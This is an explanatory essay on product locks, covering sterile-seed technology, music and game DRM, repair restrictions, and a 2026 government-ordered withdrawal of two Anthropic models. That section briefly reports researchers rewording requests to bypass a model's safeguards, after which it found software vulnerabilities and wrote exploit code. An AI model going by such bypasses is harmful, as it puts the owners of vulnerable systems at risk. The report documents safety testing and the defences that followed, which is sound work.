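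In comments sent to FAO in January 2003, the US government replied that companies would not pay to add the technology unless it added value, and that farmers who did not want the seeds would not buy them. The first claim does not show that farmers benefit, since a company could recover the cost through repeat sales. The second is stronger, because a company cannot charge much extra for a sterile variety if farmers can buy an equally good fertile one elsewhere.

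That choice is only useful if fertile varieties keep improving. Jefferson and colleagues noted that public plant breeding was shrinking, that a few companies controlled much of the new technology, and that some governments offered farmers credit only if they adopted a set package of seed and chemicals. The United States replied in its comments that monopoly pricing of seed was highly unlikely and had not happened with earlier biotechnology. Both sides were predicting a market that did not yet exist. Free choice also could not resolve the objection that a smallholder might plant sterile grain by mistake.

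### From company pledges to a treaty decision

Public opposition affected companies before any treaty decision did. In an open letter to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation in October 1999, Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised not to commercialise sterile-seed technology. Monsanto was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land. AstraZeneca, formed that year by a merger that included Zeneca, made a similar promise.

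The companies' pledges were voluntary, and the companies could reinterpret them. Monsanto later described its pledge as covering food crops, which left out cotton, and in 2007 it bought Delta and Pine Land. The pledges came before the treaty decision, so that decision cannot be the only reason the seeds never reached farmers. The technology was also unfinished, and companies had other ways to stop farmers from saving seed.

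The first proposals under the Convention on Biological Diversity were mild. The document that contained the 1999 expert paper also included draft recommendations, which called for more studies and invited governments to consider whether they needed new rules, but did not ask them to withhold approval. The treaty's scientific advisory body considered the paper in June 1999. Its *SBSTTA 4 Recommendation IV/5* noted the experts' view that sales were still some way off, but went further than the draft by proposing that governments not approve the products for field testing until data could justify it.

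The countries that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted that proposal at their conference in May 2000 as Decision V/5, whose text appears in the Convention's *Agricultural Biodiversity*. The decision recommends that products containing the technology "should not be approved by Parties for field testing" until scientific data can justify the tests. The reason it gives is that "in the current absence of reliable data on genetic use restriction technologies", governments had no adequate basis for assessing the risks.

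Before commercial use, governments should also see strictly controlled and openly conducted assessments of the effects on ecology, farmers' livelihoods, biological diversity, food security and human health. A company would therefore need evidence of how the sterility affected the people who had to live with it, as well as proof that sterile seed kept its genes from spreading.

The decision makes no exception for trait control, which Jefferson and colleagues had thought much less restrictive, or for containment, which the FAO panel would accept a few months later. A recommendation that treated each use separately would have matched the arguments better, but governments would then have needed a way to keep a company from getting approval for containment and using the same seeds to stop farmers from saving seed.

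### Who has to supply the missing data

By 2003 there was still very little data, and people drew opposite conclusions from this. That year's expert group had 23 participants from governments, international bodies, industry, indigenous peoples' organisations and other groups. It described every harm and benefit on its list as only potential. Because of the lack of data, it recommended that the Convention reaffirm its decision and that governments consider rules against approving the technology for field tests or sale.

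A US official and the two industry representatives disagreed with those recommendations. In its comments to FAO, the US government cited the same shortage of data to argue against "unwarranted restrictions" on research. It accused FAO of speculating about dangers while playing down benefits, and asked for a separate scientific assessment of each product. The US had a stake in the technology because its agriculture department co-owned the patent, but its complaint about the evidence was accurate. It said that no variety with the technology existed outside a laboratory, where the patented approach had worked in tobacco.

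The disagreement was about who should bear the burden of proof. The Convention put it on those who wanted to release the seeds. This is reasonable for a harm that is hard to reverse, such as a gene spreading through wild plants, and the companies were best placed to pay for the tests. But farmers were already growing other modified crops on millions of hectares without this form of containment. If sterility would have made some of those crops safer, the delay also did harm that nobody was measuring.

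The decision could also make its own condition difficult to meet. Some questions about containment can only be answered with field tests, which governments were not supposed to approve without data. Laboratories and greenhouses could supply the first results, so the condition was not impossible to meet. But once the largest companies had promised not to sell the seeds, they had little reason to pay for the tests.

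### Granada and Curitiba

The argument over assessing each product separately peaked in 2006. In January, a working group of the Convention met in Granada, Spain, and drafted a text that kept Decision V/5 but added a reference to case-by-case risk assessment. Third World Network's *CBD's Terminator Technology moratorium reaffirmed, but weakened* reported that campaigners at the meeting condemned this as a betrayal of farmers and indigenous people. They feared the new wording would let individual countries start approving products.

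The full conference met in Curitiba, Brazil, in March. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 March 2006* (2006), Malaysia spoke for the G-77 and China, a large group of developing countries, and asked the conference to delete the clause. Argentina and Norway supported the request, while New Zealand, Australia and Switzerland wanted to keep the clause, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries.

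The opponents of the clause won. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP 8 Decision VIII/23* reaffirms Decision V/5 of 2000, encourages more research within its terms and leaves out the wording on case-by-case assessment, which might have made approval easier. But Decision V/5 already allowed approval after suitable tests and assessments, and the conference did not change that, so a particular product could still be approved in principle.

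### Why "moratorium" is accurate and "ban" is not

The decision recommends that governments withhold approval until they have certain evidence. It does not forbid approval permanently, penalize governments that grant approval anyway, or tell laboratories to stop their research. The United States, where the patent originated, has never joined the Convention. People on both sides have nevertheless called the decision a ban. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–31 March 2006* (2006), for example, refers to a "ban on field testing".

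"De facto moratorium" is more accurate because the decision describes a pause, and the seeds stayed off the market in practice without a binding prohibition. Neither the 2000 nor the 2006 text has an end date, so the recommendation continued past the 2024 and 2026 conferences unless one of them changed it. The decisions of those two meetings would show the current position.

National law can go further. Brazil's Biosafety Law of 2005 prohibited the use, sale, registration, patenting and licensing of genetic use restriction technologies. Its definition covered sterility and the chemical control of fertility, but not a switch for an unrelated trait such as insect resistance. India's plant variety law of 2001 refused registration to varieties containing the technology, which denies a breeder legal rights over them but does not itself prohibit their sale.

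Governments that object mainly to the loss of seed saving may need a specific law of this kind. FAO warned that they could not use ordinary biosafety rules to prohibit the technology if nobody could show a specific threat to food or the environment. A well-made sterile seed might pass every biosafety test and still leave farmers dependent on its seller.

### Forecasts of crop yields

Because there were no sales of sterile seed to study, the economists Timo Goeschl and Timothy Swanson studied hybrid crops instead in *The Development Impact of Genetic Use Restriction Technologies* (2003). Farmers who grow hybrids also have to return for new seed, and hybrids have been on sale for decades, so their history offers some evidence of how improvements spread when copying is difficult. Goeschl and Swanson forecast that sterile seed would slow the spread of yield gains to developing countries, and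 that the countries furthest behind would do worst.

In the forecast, better protection can encourage companies to invest, which raises the best yields faster. But it can also slow the spread of new varieties to poor countries, because local farmers and breeders cannot copy or adapt them.

Suppose the best yields start at 100 and grow by 2% a year without the lock, and a poor country plants varieties that are five years old. After 20 years, its yield is about 135. Now suppose the lock raises growth to 3% but increases the delay to 15 years. After 20 years, the poor country's yield is about 116, while farmers using the newest seed get 181 instead of 149. The poor country's yield would not reach its no-lock level until about year 35. These numbers are invented, but they show how a lock can increase innovation and still leave some people worse off for a generation.

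The forecast's reliability depends on how closely sterile seeds resemble hybrids. Hybrid maize may have spread slowly because of poor roads, expensive fertiliser or a lack of varieties suited to local conditions, none of which a change in copy protection would fix. Farmers can also breed from the seeds that hybrids produce, so sterility might slow the spread of improvements even more. Goeschl and Swanson's work is a reason to expect uneven effects, but it can't provide the measurement that the Convention found missing.

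### Patents and contracts instead of sterile seed

Companies could restrict replanting without sterile seed. By 1999 some already used contracts that forbade farmers to save seed from modified crops. Jefferson and colleagues reported that these contracts were unpopular but that many farmers accepted them because they expected the crops to be worth it. Companies could also enforce the restriction through patents, even against farmers who had not signed a contract for that seed.

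The US Supreme Court considered this issue in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013). Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought cheap soybeans from a grain elevator, a business that stores and sells harvested grain. He planted them and sprayed the crop with a weedkiller that only plants with Monsanto's patented trait would survive. Then he saved seed from the survivors and repeated the process for several years. Bowman argued that Monsanto's patent rights over those beans had ended with their first sale.

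The court unanimously disagreed. A buyer of a patented product may use it or resell it, but may not make new copies, and the court held that growing more soybeans was making copies. Bowman owed Monsanto $84,456. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and left open how the rule would apply to other products that copy themselves.

Monsanto therefore got much of what a sterility lock would have given it, but it had to find out what Bowman was doing and persuade judges that the law was on its side. Sterile beans would not have grown, which would have been cheaper for the company and left Bowman no occasion to argue his case in court.

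The law also has limits that a toxin gene lacks. A patent covers only a new invention, applies only in countries that grant it and usually expires after 20 years. Many countries' plant variety laws let farmers replant protected seed and let breeders use it to develop new varieties. Sterility would block both uses wherever the seed went, and it would never expire.

Monsanto's last US patent on its first herbicide-resistant soybean trait expired in 2015, and farmers could then legally save seed from varieties that no other patent or contract covered. If the company had relied on sterility instead, saved beans would still not sprout. The patent on the sterility method has also expired, so other companies can now use it without the owners' permission, but this doesn't help farmers save seed from sterile plants.

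## Sales and survey data on how buyers respond to locks

Unlike sterile seed, locked music and games went on sale, and millions of people bought them. Some of these products lost their locks while similar ones stayed locked, and economists have compared the two groups to estimate how locks affect sales.

### Music without copy protection

Early download shops such as Apple's iTunes sold songs with DRM that made them hard to copy or play on other companies' devices. In April 2007 EMI, one of the four major record companies, dropped DRM from its whole catalogue. Sony, Universal and Warner did not fully follow until April 2009. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used those two years as a natural experiment.

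The method compares changes instead of levels. Suppose EMI's albums went from 100 online sales a month to 132, while similar albums from the other companies went from 100 to 120. The unlocked albums would then have sold 10% more than the market's growth explains. Zhang did this with monthly US sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before EMI's decision, using the equation

*log(online sales + 1) = β × (EMI album after April 2007) + album effect + month effect + controls*

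The album effect covers whatever stays constant about an album, such as its genre, and the month effect covers changes that affect all albums, such as the growth of iTunes. The controls include the album's CD sales. β then measures the extra change in EMI's online sales once the lock was gone. Zhang's main estimate of β is 0.099, or about 10% more sales, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 18%.

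Little-known albums accounted for the gain. Those that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years gained about 30%, and the later journal version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* reports 40% for low sellers. Albums that had sold over a million copies showed no clear change, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a quarter.

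Zhang argues that friends could now share songs, and some people who discovered an artist this way then bought the music. To test this, she looked at artists such as Al Green, who had released albums with both EMI and another major company. The other company's albums were still locked, so they were no more convenient than before. Sales of the low-selling ones still rose by about 19% to 27%, which suggests that discovery mattered more than convenience.

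The main weakness of these results is that only one company removed its locks, so anything else that changed at EMI in 2007 could be mistaken for an effect of dropping DRM. A private equity firm bought EMI that year, and Apple sold the unlocked tracks at higher sound quality and, at first, a higher price. The Al Green test does not rule out better promotion of EMI's artists, which could also have helped their albums with other companies. Zhang did find that EMI's sales were not already rising relative to other companies' sales before April 2007. She had no data on piracy, so illegal copying may have risen along with sales.

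### Games after the lock breaks

Denuvo is software that game publishers add to PC games to stop people from playing pirated copies. Hacker groups remove it from some games within days and from others only after months. The economist William Volckmann used these differences in timing in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (2025). According to heise online's *Games*, he studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

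Volckmann compared the revenue of games whose copy protection had been cracked with that of games whose protection still held. TechSpot reports that an early crack costs a game about 20% of its total revenue, and that Denuvo protected about 15% of revenue on average. A crack that appeared after twelve weeks made almost no difference, because most games have earned nearly all their revenue by then.

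This comparison is fair only if the timing of cracks is random. If hackers first targeted games whose sales were about to fall anyway, the crack would appear to cause a fall that was already coming. Volckmann looked for features that predicted an early crack, including price and user ratings, and found none. That is reassuring, but 86 games are too few to detect a weak pattern, and hackers may know things about a game that its price and ratings don't reflect. Steam also doesn't publish each game's sales, so outsiders have to rely on revenue estimates.

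### Why both results can be right

Zhang found that removing a lock raised sales, and Volckmann found that breaking one lowered them, but they measured different things. Zhang compared locked albums with unlocked ones, so her estimate includes the sales that the lock had been preventing. Every game in Volckmann's sample came with the Denuvo lock, and paying customers usually still had it after the crack, so his estimate leaves out people who refuse to buy games with Denuvo.

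Suppose a game would earn $100 with no lock and no piracy, and piracy reduces whatever it would otherwise earn by 20%.

| | Lock puts off 5% of buyers | Lock puts off 30% of buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Lock holds | $95 | $70 |
| Hackers crack the lock | $76 | $56 |
| Publisher uses no lock | $80 | $80 |

The crack costs the publisher 20% in both columns, and Volckmann's method can detect only that loss. But the lock earns the publisher $15 in the first column and costs it $10 in the second.

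The two products also differed in how easily a pirate could get an unlocked copy. EMI sold the same songs on CDs, most of which anyone could copy onto a computer, so DRM on downloads did very little to keep the songs from pirates. EMI's former head of digital operations told Zhang that no form of DRM had ever stopped flagrant piracy. A new Denuvo game has no unlocked edition until someone cracks it, so the lock can prevent free copies for a few weeks.

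An AI vendor is in the game publisher's position unless customers can already download an equally good model without the limit, which would put it in EMI's. TechSpot notes that several large publishers remove Denuvo some months after launch, when most of the sales it protects have been made. A vendor that keeps a limit long after rivals offer the same capability without one would need some reason other than protecting early sales.

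### Two locks that failed

Sony BMG and Keurig both introduced locks that buyers rejected. Neither case had a comparison group, so both are weaker evidence than the two sales studies.

In 2005 Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software when someone played them on a Windows computer. One of the programs, XCP, hid itself by concealing every file whose name began with certain characters. At the end of October the security researcher Mark Russinovich found it on his own computer and published his findings. Within two weeks, criminals were starting the names of their malware with the same characters so that XCP would hide it too. Sony BMG's first removal tool opened another security hole. The company recalled the discs, faced lawsuits, and in 2007 agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission to compensate people whose computers the software had damaged.

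Customers had bought about two million XCP discs before the recall. Hardly any of them knew what the lock did, so those sales are not evidence that they accepted it. The recall soon took the discs off the shelves, so there is also no way to tell how many people would have bought one knowing about the lock. The case shows more clearly that a lock with deep access to a customer's machine can endanger that customer.

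Keurig makes coffee machines that brew from single-serving pods. Its main pod patents expired in 2012, and other companies began selling cheaper pods. The Keurig 2.0, which went on sale in 2014, had a sensor that detected a special ink on the lid, and the machine would not brew pods without it. Keurig said that recognising the pod let the machine brew it properly. Rivals copied the ink or gave away clips that bypassed the sensor, and customers complained, particularly about losing the refillable filter that had worked in older machines. Sales of brewers and accessories fell by 23% in the first quarter of 2015 compared with a year earlier. That May the chief executive admitted that dropping the refillable filter had been a mistake and promised to bring it back.

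The timing suggests that the lock hurt sales. But the new machine also cost more than some older models, many households already owned a Keurig, and shops may have been selling off stock. Nobody sold an otherwise identical machine without the sensor, so we can't tell how much of the 23% drop was due to the lock. Keurig's customers could also buy a different coffee machine, which is much easier than moving a company's software to another AI model.

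### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, AI customers lost access to a leading model overnight. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as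 the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to word requests that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write such code. If that is right, the bypass added very little to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

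Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When a request is flagged, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

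When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7. After that they had to buy credits. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, described this change as a second restriction, this time imposed by Anthropic itself. Anyone who gave up on Fable 5 in July could therefore have been reacting to the June order, the stricter filter or the price.

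Because the government imposed the withdrawal, customers' reactions are little evidence of whether they accept a vendor's safety reasons. The reactions are better evidence of what customers do when they can lose access to a hosted model, which cannot happen with weights they have already downloaded.

### Whether customers moved to open-weight models

Two companies that pass developers' requests on to many AI models publish figures on where the requests go, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. On one of them, OpenRouter, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% of tokens in January to 33% by June, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models*. Weekly figures in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), published on an individual's website, show that the three companies' share was already 33% in the week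 before Fable 5 came out, although the PYMNTS headline attributes a shift to the restrictions.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together | 33.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| GLM | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

GLM is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The zeros are too low, because *Quantitative Analysis* also counts about 63 billion tokens a day for an older GLM model in early June, nearly 2% of traffic. Even so, GLM's share rose about five percentage points while Anthropic's fell three, and *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

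But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the order. It was a strong coding model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and developers would have tried it even without the order. DeepSeek, whose models are also open-weight and were unaffected by any US order, lost share over the same weeks. Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5's launch, because total traffic had grown. Some developers probably replaced Fable 5 with GLM-5.2, but these figures don't distinguish them from developers who were just trying a cheap new model.

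Spending followed a different pattern from token use. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers the other service, which companies use for finished products. Open-weight models there rose from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June but made up less than 4% of spending. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, about the same as in April, and Vercel reported it back at 65.1% in July. Fable 5 alone quickly reached 13.2% of spending after its return. However many customers left over the interruption, they accounted for little of the spending.

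Open-weight models on Vercel's service cost about a tenth of the average price per token. A company that switches $1,000 worth of work to one of them may pay only $100, so spending figures understate the shift to open-weight models. Token figures can overstate it, because one program left running all night can use more tokens than hundreds of people.

Open-weight models also kept growing after Fable 5 came back. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that they handled 28.4% of Vercel's tokens on June 24 and 62% on August 22. The June 24 figure is slightly below that month's average, so it shows no jump in the twelve days after the order. One day's figure proves little, but it fits steady growth better than buyers suddenly leaving Anthropic.

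Figures on paying customers show a slower change. Fortune (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that, among American businesses that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Anthropic also gained customers in Ramp's data. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that 43.8% did in August. A business can pay for both kinds of model, and many evidently do.

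Ramp found that businesses took up Fable 5 more slowly than expected, and price is a likely reason. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a Financial Times article copied to the Link mailing list, reports that Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model launched in late July, had already overtaken Fable 5 in business spending. Those customers were switching models but staying with Anthropic. Some users were also unhappy before the order. Fortune (2026) had reported anger on June 10 at limits that Fable 5 applied without notifying them.

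None of these services records why a customer chose a model. A customer may choose GLM-5.2 because it is cheap or new, because a company wants to fine-tune it, or because a manager no longer trusts a hosted model to be available next month, and the traffic looks the same in every case. Both services also miss customers who buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Download counts are a less reliable measure of use, because one copy can serve a million people or sit unused, and automated systems often download the same file repeatedly.

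Interviews can reveal buyers' reasons, but only for the people interviewed. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up, told Agence France-Presse that Fable 5 had transformed his company's work and that losing it convinced him to take open models more seriously, PYMNTS reports. This is direct evidence that the withdrawal changed at least one customer's plans, but finding out how common this was would require account-level records. Vercel or OpenRouter could compare customers who had used Fable 5 before June 12 with similar customers who hadn't, and see which group moved more of its work to open-weight models. Zhang used a similar method to compare EMI's albums with the rest.

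Even that comparison would probably understate how strongly customers of a longer-established model would react or how much they would suffer. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the order came. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, the research firm Forrester judged that companies had not yet built it deeply into their products and that most could go back to Opus 4.8 at little cost.

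### What people say and what they buy

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly whether they think a limit is justified. In its December 2019 Eurobarometer survey, the European Commission questioned roughly 27,000 people across the EU about digital devices, and 79% thought manufacturers should have to make devices easier to repair or their parts easier to replace. The question did not mention a higher price, a thicker phone or any safety risk, so respondents could agree without weighing those drawbacks.

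Two American ballot measures are better evidence because the voters were making law. In November 2020, Massachusetts voted on whether car owners and independent garages should get access to the repair data that newer cars transmit wirelessly. Carmakers paid for advertisements warning that criminals could use the data to find and follow drivers, but about 75% voted for access. In November 2023, about 84% of Maine voters approved a similar measure. These voters had heard a safety argument for a lock and rejected it. The results may not carry over to AI, since the votes were about cars and many voters already used the garages they wanted to help.

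In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults how much confidence they had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% had little or none. The question was about conduct in general, so the result doesn't show how people view built-in limits. Someone who distrusts AI companies might see a particular limit as an excuse to make money, or might want many more limits because the companies seem reckless.

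Other polls suggest that the second view is common. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025. Asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. This question is more informative than Eurobarometer's because it tells respondents that rules could slow development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls, surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it is proven safe or never developed. The institute's interest in that answer is a reason to give it less weight, but the result is consistent with Gallup's.

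People can support government rules without supporting a vendor's own locks. These polls also predate the events of June 2026, and their respondents were thinking of limits in general. A developer whose ordinary request was just sent to a weaker model might answer differently.

People's purchases don't necessarily reflect what they think of a lock. A growing number of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in the months after the withdrawal, which indicates that they found the models worth the money, but not what they thought of the filters. Video game players generally dislike the Denuvo lock, heise online reports, and RSM's *Studie*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, mentions research suggesting that games with it get worse ratings. Still, enough players buy those games that publishers keep paying for the lock.

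## Official inquiries into repair and research locks

Sales figures and surveys show how people respond to a lock, but not whether it prevents harm. Several US government bodies have examined makers' claims that locks prevent harm, mostly for locks on repair. They rarely had good data, so their conclusions depended largely on which side had to prove its case.

### The Federal Trade Commission's call for evidence

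The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, began studying limits on repair in 2019, and Congress later asked it for a report. FTC staff called for research, invited comments and held a half-day workshop with manufacturers, repairers and state legislators. They received 68 comments and 22 research submissions, most of which contained no research. The FTC's report to Congress, *Nixing the Fix* (2021), weighs manufacturers' reasons for limiting repair against this evidence.

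Some of the limits were physical, such as glued-in batteries, and others were in software. The repair website iFixit reported that replacing an iPhone's screen disabled a display feature, even if the replacement was a genuine screen from an identical phone. A car-parts company described software that ties a part to a single vehicle, so a salvaged part will not work in another car. The FTC judged such practices by their effects, not the makers' intentions.

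Safety was one of the makers' main arguments. They said an untrained person could get a shock from a microwave oven or burns from a lithium battery, and that a badly repaired smoke alarm might not go off. When the FTC asked for data on the risks of independent repair, the makers reported one accident, in which a phone overheated on an aircraft in 2011 because of a loose screw in the battery compartment. Australian investigators thought an unauthorised repairer had probably left the screw there. One accident can't show that authorised shops are safer, and the FTC pointed out that new phones catch fire too, as Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 did in 2016.

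Some of the danger came from the makers' own choices. Many devices use a lithium cell called the 18650, which comes in about six chemistries that look identical from outside. The labels FTC staff saw didn't distinguish them. Fitting the wrong one can start a fire, and the battery industry raised this as a concern about independent repair. The FTC replied that makers could print the chemistry on the label and tell repairers which one each device needs. This less restrictive alternative would reduce the same risk at little cost without limiting who may do the work.

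The makers' cybersecurity argument is closer to what AI vendors say, because it concerns harm to other people. The trade association CompTIA warned that criminals could use repair information to attack everyone on the owner's network. The FTC found no empirical evidence that independent shops were more or less likely than authorised ones to misuse customers' data. It thought independent shops could manage the security risks equally well if they had the same parts and information.

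Makers also feared that bad repairs by others would lead to lawsuits and damage their reputations. FTC staff asked for figures on this, publicly and in private meetings, but got none. The FTC concluded that makers' intellectual property rights were often not an insurmountable obstacle to repair, but it didn't attempt a full analysis. Two commissioners noted that this made it hard to weigh the costs and benefits of the restrictions.

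The closest thing to a measurement was a 2019 survey of equipment dealers. Among those who had recently serviced modified machines, 54% had seen safety features removed or disabled, and 45% had seen the same done to emissions controls. The FTC set the survey aside because it covered deliberate modification, not repair. That was reasonable for an inquiry into repair, but AI vendors worry mainly about deliberate modification. The percentages are also shares of dealers, so they don't show what share of machines had been altered.

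The FTC concluded that there was "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions", and its commissioners voted 4–0 to send the report to Congress. The agency ran no trial and did not compare injury rates. It relied on what people volunteered, although it can order companies to hand over information.

Still, the makers were in the best position to supply the missing figures. Microsoft, for example, said it frequently received devices that had failed because of outside repairs, but didn't say how many. If a company could easily produce a number that would help its case and doesn't, that counts somewhat against it, though not conclusively, since a company might also keep injury figures private for fear of lawsuits.

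The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 explicitly puts the burden of proof on makers. A company can't make a warranty depend on the customer using its own parts or repair service unless it provides them free or gets a waiver from the FTC. For a waiver, it must show that the product won't work without them and that the waiver is in the public interest. The FTC has refused all three requests it has received. But the rule covers only warranties, and a software lock can steer customers to the maker's repair shops without any warranty condition.

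### Servicing medical devices

Medical devices are a harder case than phones, because a bad repair can injure a patient who did not choose the repairer. Device makers wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hold independent repair companies to some of the quality rules they follow themselves. The independents replied that nobody had shown a need for this. In 2017 Congress told the agency to report on the issue, and the FDA's *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* (2018) combines four searches for evidence.

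| Evidence | Records examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published studies since 2008 | 502 articles | One addressed the question, without enough detail to answer it |
| Search by ECRI, a safety research institute, of incident reports from 2006–2015 | 2,114,303 reports | 86 problems related to servicing |
| FDA search of incident reports from 1992 to June 2017 | All public reports | 4,301 mentioned a repair by an outside company |
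| Complaints to the FDA since 2009 | 68 relevant complaints | 40 concerned servicing |

The 4,301 reports included 40 deaths and 294 serious injuries, but a report that mentions a repair doesn't show that the repair caused the harm. The FDA had enough information to attribute only three of the deaths to servicing. Two of those killed were engineers working on scanners, and the third death followed the incorrect reinstallation of a rail for a patient lift. Manufacturers filed 4,240 of the reports. They are required by law to report incidents, but they also compete with the repair companies they were reporting on.

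Of the 40 complaints about servicing, 29 were against makers and 10 against independents. Some were about makers withholding manuals or parts, so the counts don't show that makers do worse repairs. In the only complaint that reported injuries, two patients were hurt after an independent company allegedly repaired an infusion pump with defective parts.

The FDA found that most of the comments, complaints and incident reports alleging bad servicing were about remanufacturing, although for the complaints alone the figure was 28 of 68. It defines servicing as returning a device to its original specification, and remanufacturing as significantly changing the device's performance, safety or intended use. Remanufacturers already have to follow the rules for manufacturers, so these cases were a reason to enforce existing rules rather than write new ones for repairers.

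The FDA decided that the evidence was insufficient to conclude "whether or not there is a widespread public health concern" that would justify new rules, so it imposed none. It also said that many manufacturers and independent servicers provide safe, high-quality servicing, and that the US healthcare system depends on independent servicers remaining available.

Tara Federici of AdvaMed, a device makers' association, had objected at a 2016 workshop that missing data is not proof of safety. Independent repair companies don't have to report incidents, she said, so the figures omit harm from bad servicing. After the report came out, AdvaMed told the agency that it still disagreed in key respects.

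The objection is strong. The FDA itself acknowledged persistent underreporting and said that poor service records make it harder to find the root cause of a failure. The 334 deaths and serious injuries come to about 13 a year. The data can't rule out that servicing causes close to zero a year, which would be true if it caused hardly any of the 334 and few other cases went unreported, or about 260 a year, which would be true if it caused all of them and only one in 20 such cases reached the FDA.

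But the same gap affects makers' own repairs, so it doesn't show that independents are more dangerous. The FDA also doubted that making independents report incidents would produce the information it needed. It wanted systematic figures on error rates by device and type of repairer, and proposed that makers, hospitals and independents collect them together. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Servicing* pointed out that the agency had no concrete plan for doing so.

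People have since treated the report as more reassuring than it is. An association of independent repairers cited the three deaths to the FTC as evidence that there was "no significant safety problem". The FTC repeated this in a footnote but added that the FDA had found the evidence insufficient to decide either way.

### Section 1201 and its exemptions

In both of those inquiries, thin evidence hurt the makers, but under US copyright law it hurts the person who wants to break a lock. Section 1201, which Congress added in 1998 to combat digital piracy, bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so the law can protect a lock on a tractor or a ventilator as well as on a film. In 2015 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, told Congress that people were uneasy about this because repairing a car or farm machine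 had never before involved copyright.

Congress wrote some permanent exceptions into the law and created a procedure for temporary ones. Every three years, anyone can petition for an exemption. The Register studies the evidence and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the evidence must show that:

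- the lock controls access to at least some copyrighted works;
- the intended use probably doesn't infringe copyright;
- the ban on breaking locks is what prevents that use;
- the ban is harming users now or probably will within three years.

Each point must be more likely than not to be true, and "mere inconveniences" do not count as harm. The Register then weighs the harm to users against the harm an exemption might do, including to the market for the copyrighted work.

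A successful petitioner gets only a limited right. An exemption lasts three years, although renewal has been simpler since 2018. It lets people break a lock, but the Librarian can't waive a separate ban on supplying the tools to do it. It also doesn't override contracts or other laws, or require the manufacturer to provide a password or a manual. A farmer who can't write software may therefore have no lawful way to get the tool needed to use the exemption.

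Petitioners have nevertheless become more successful. The Librarian granted two exemptions in 2000, and the Register recommended more than two dozen in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, thinks makers misuse the law. NTIA (2024) wrote that the records of these proceedings contain many examples of locks used for purposes unrelated to copyright, such as hindering independent repair and research that could reveal a product's flaws.

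### The tractor exemption

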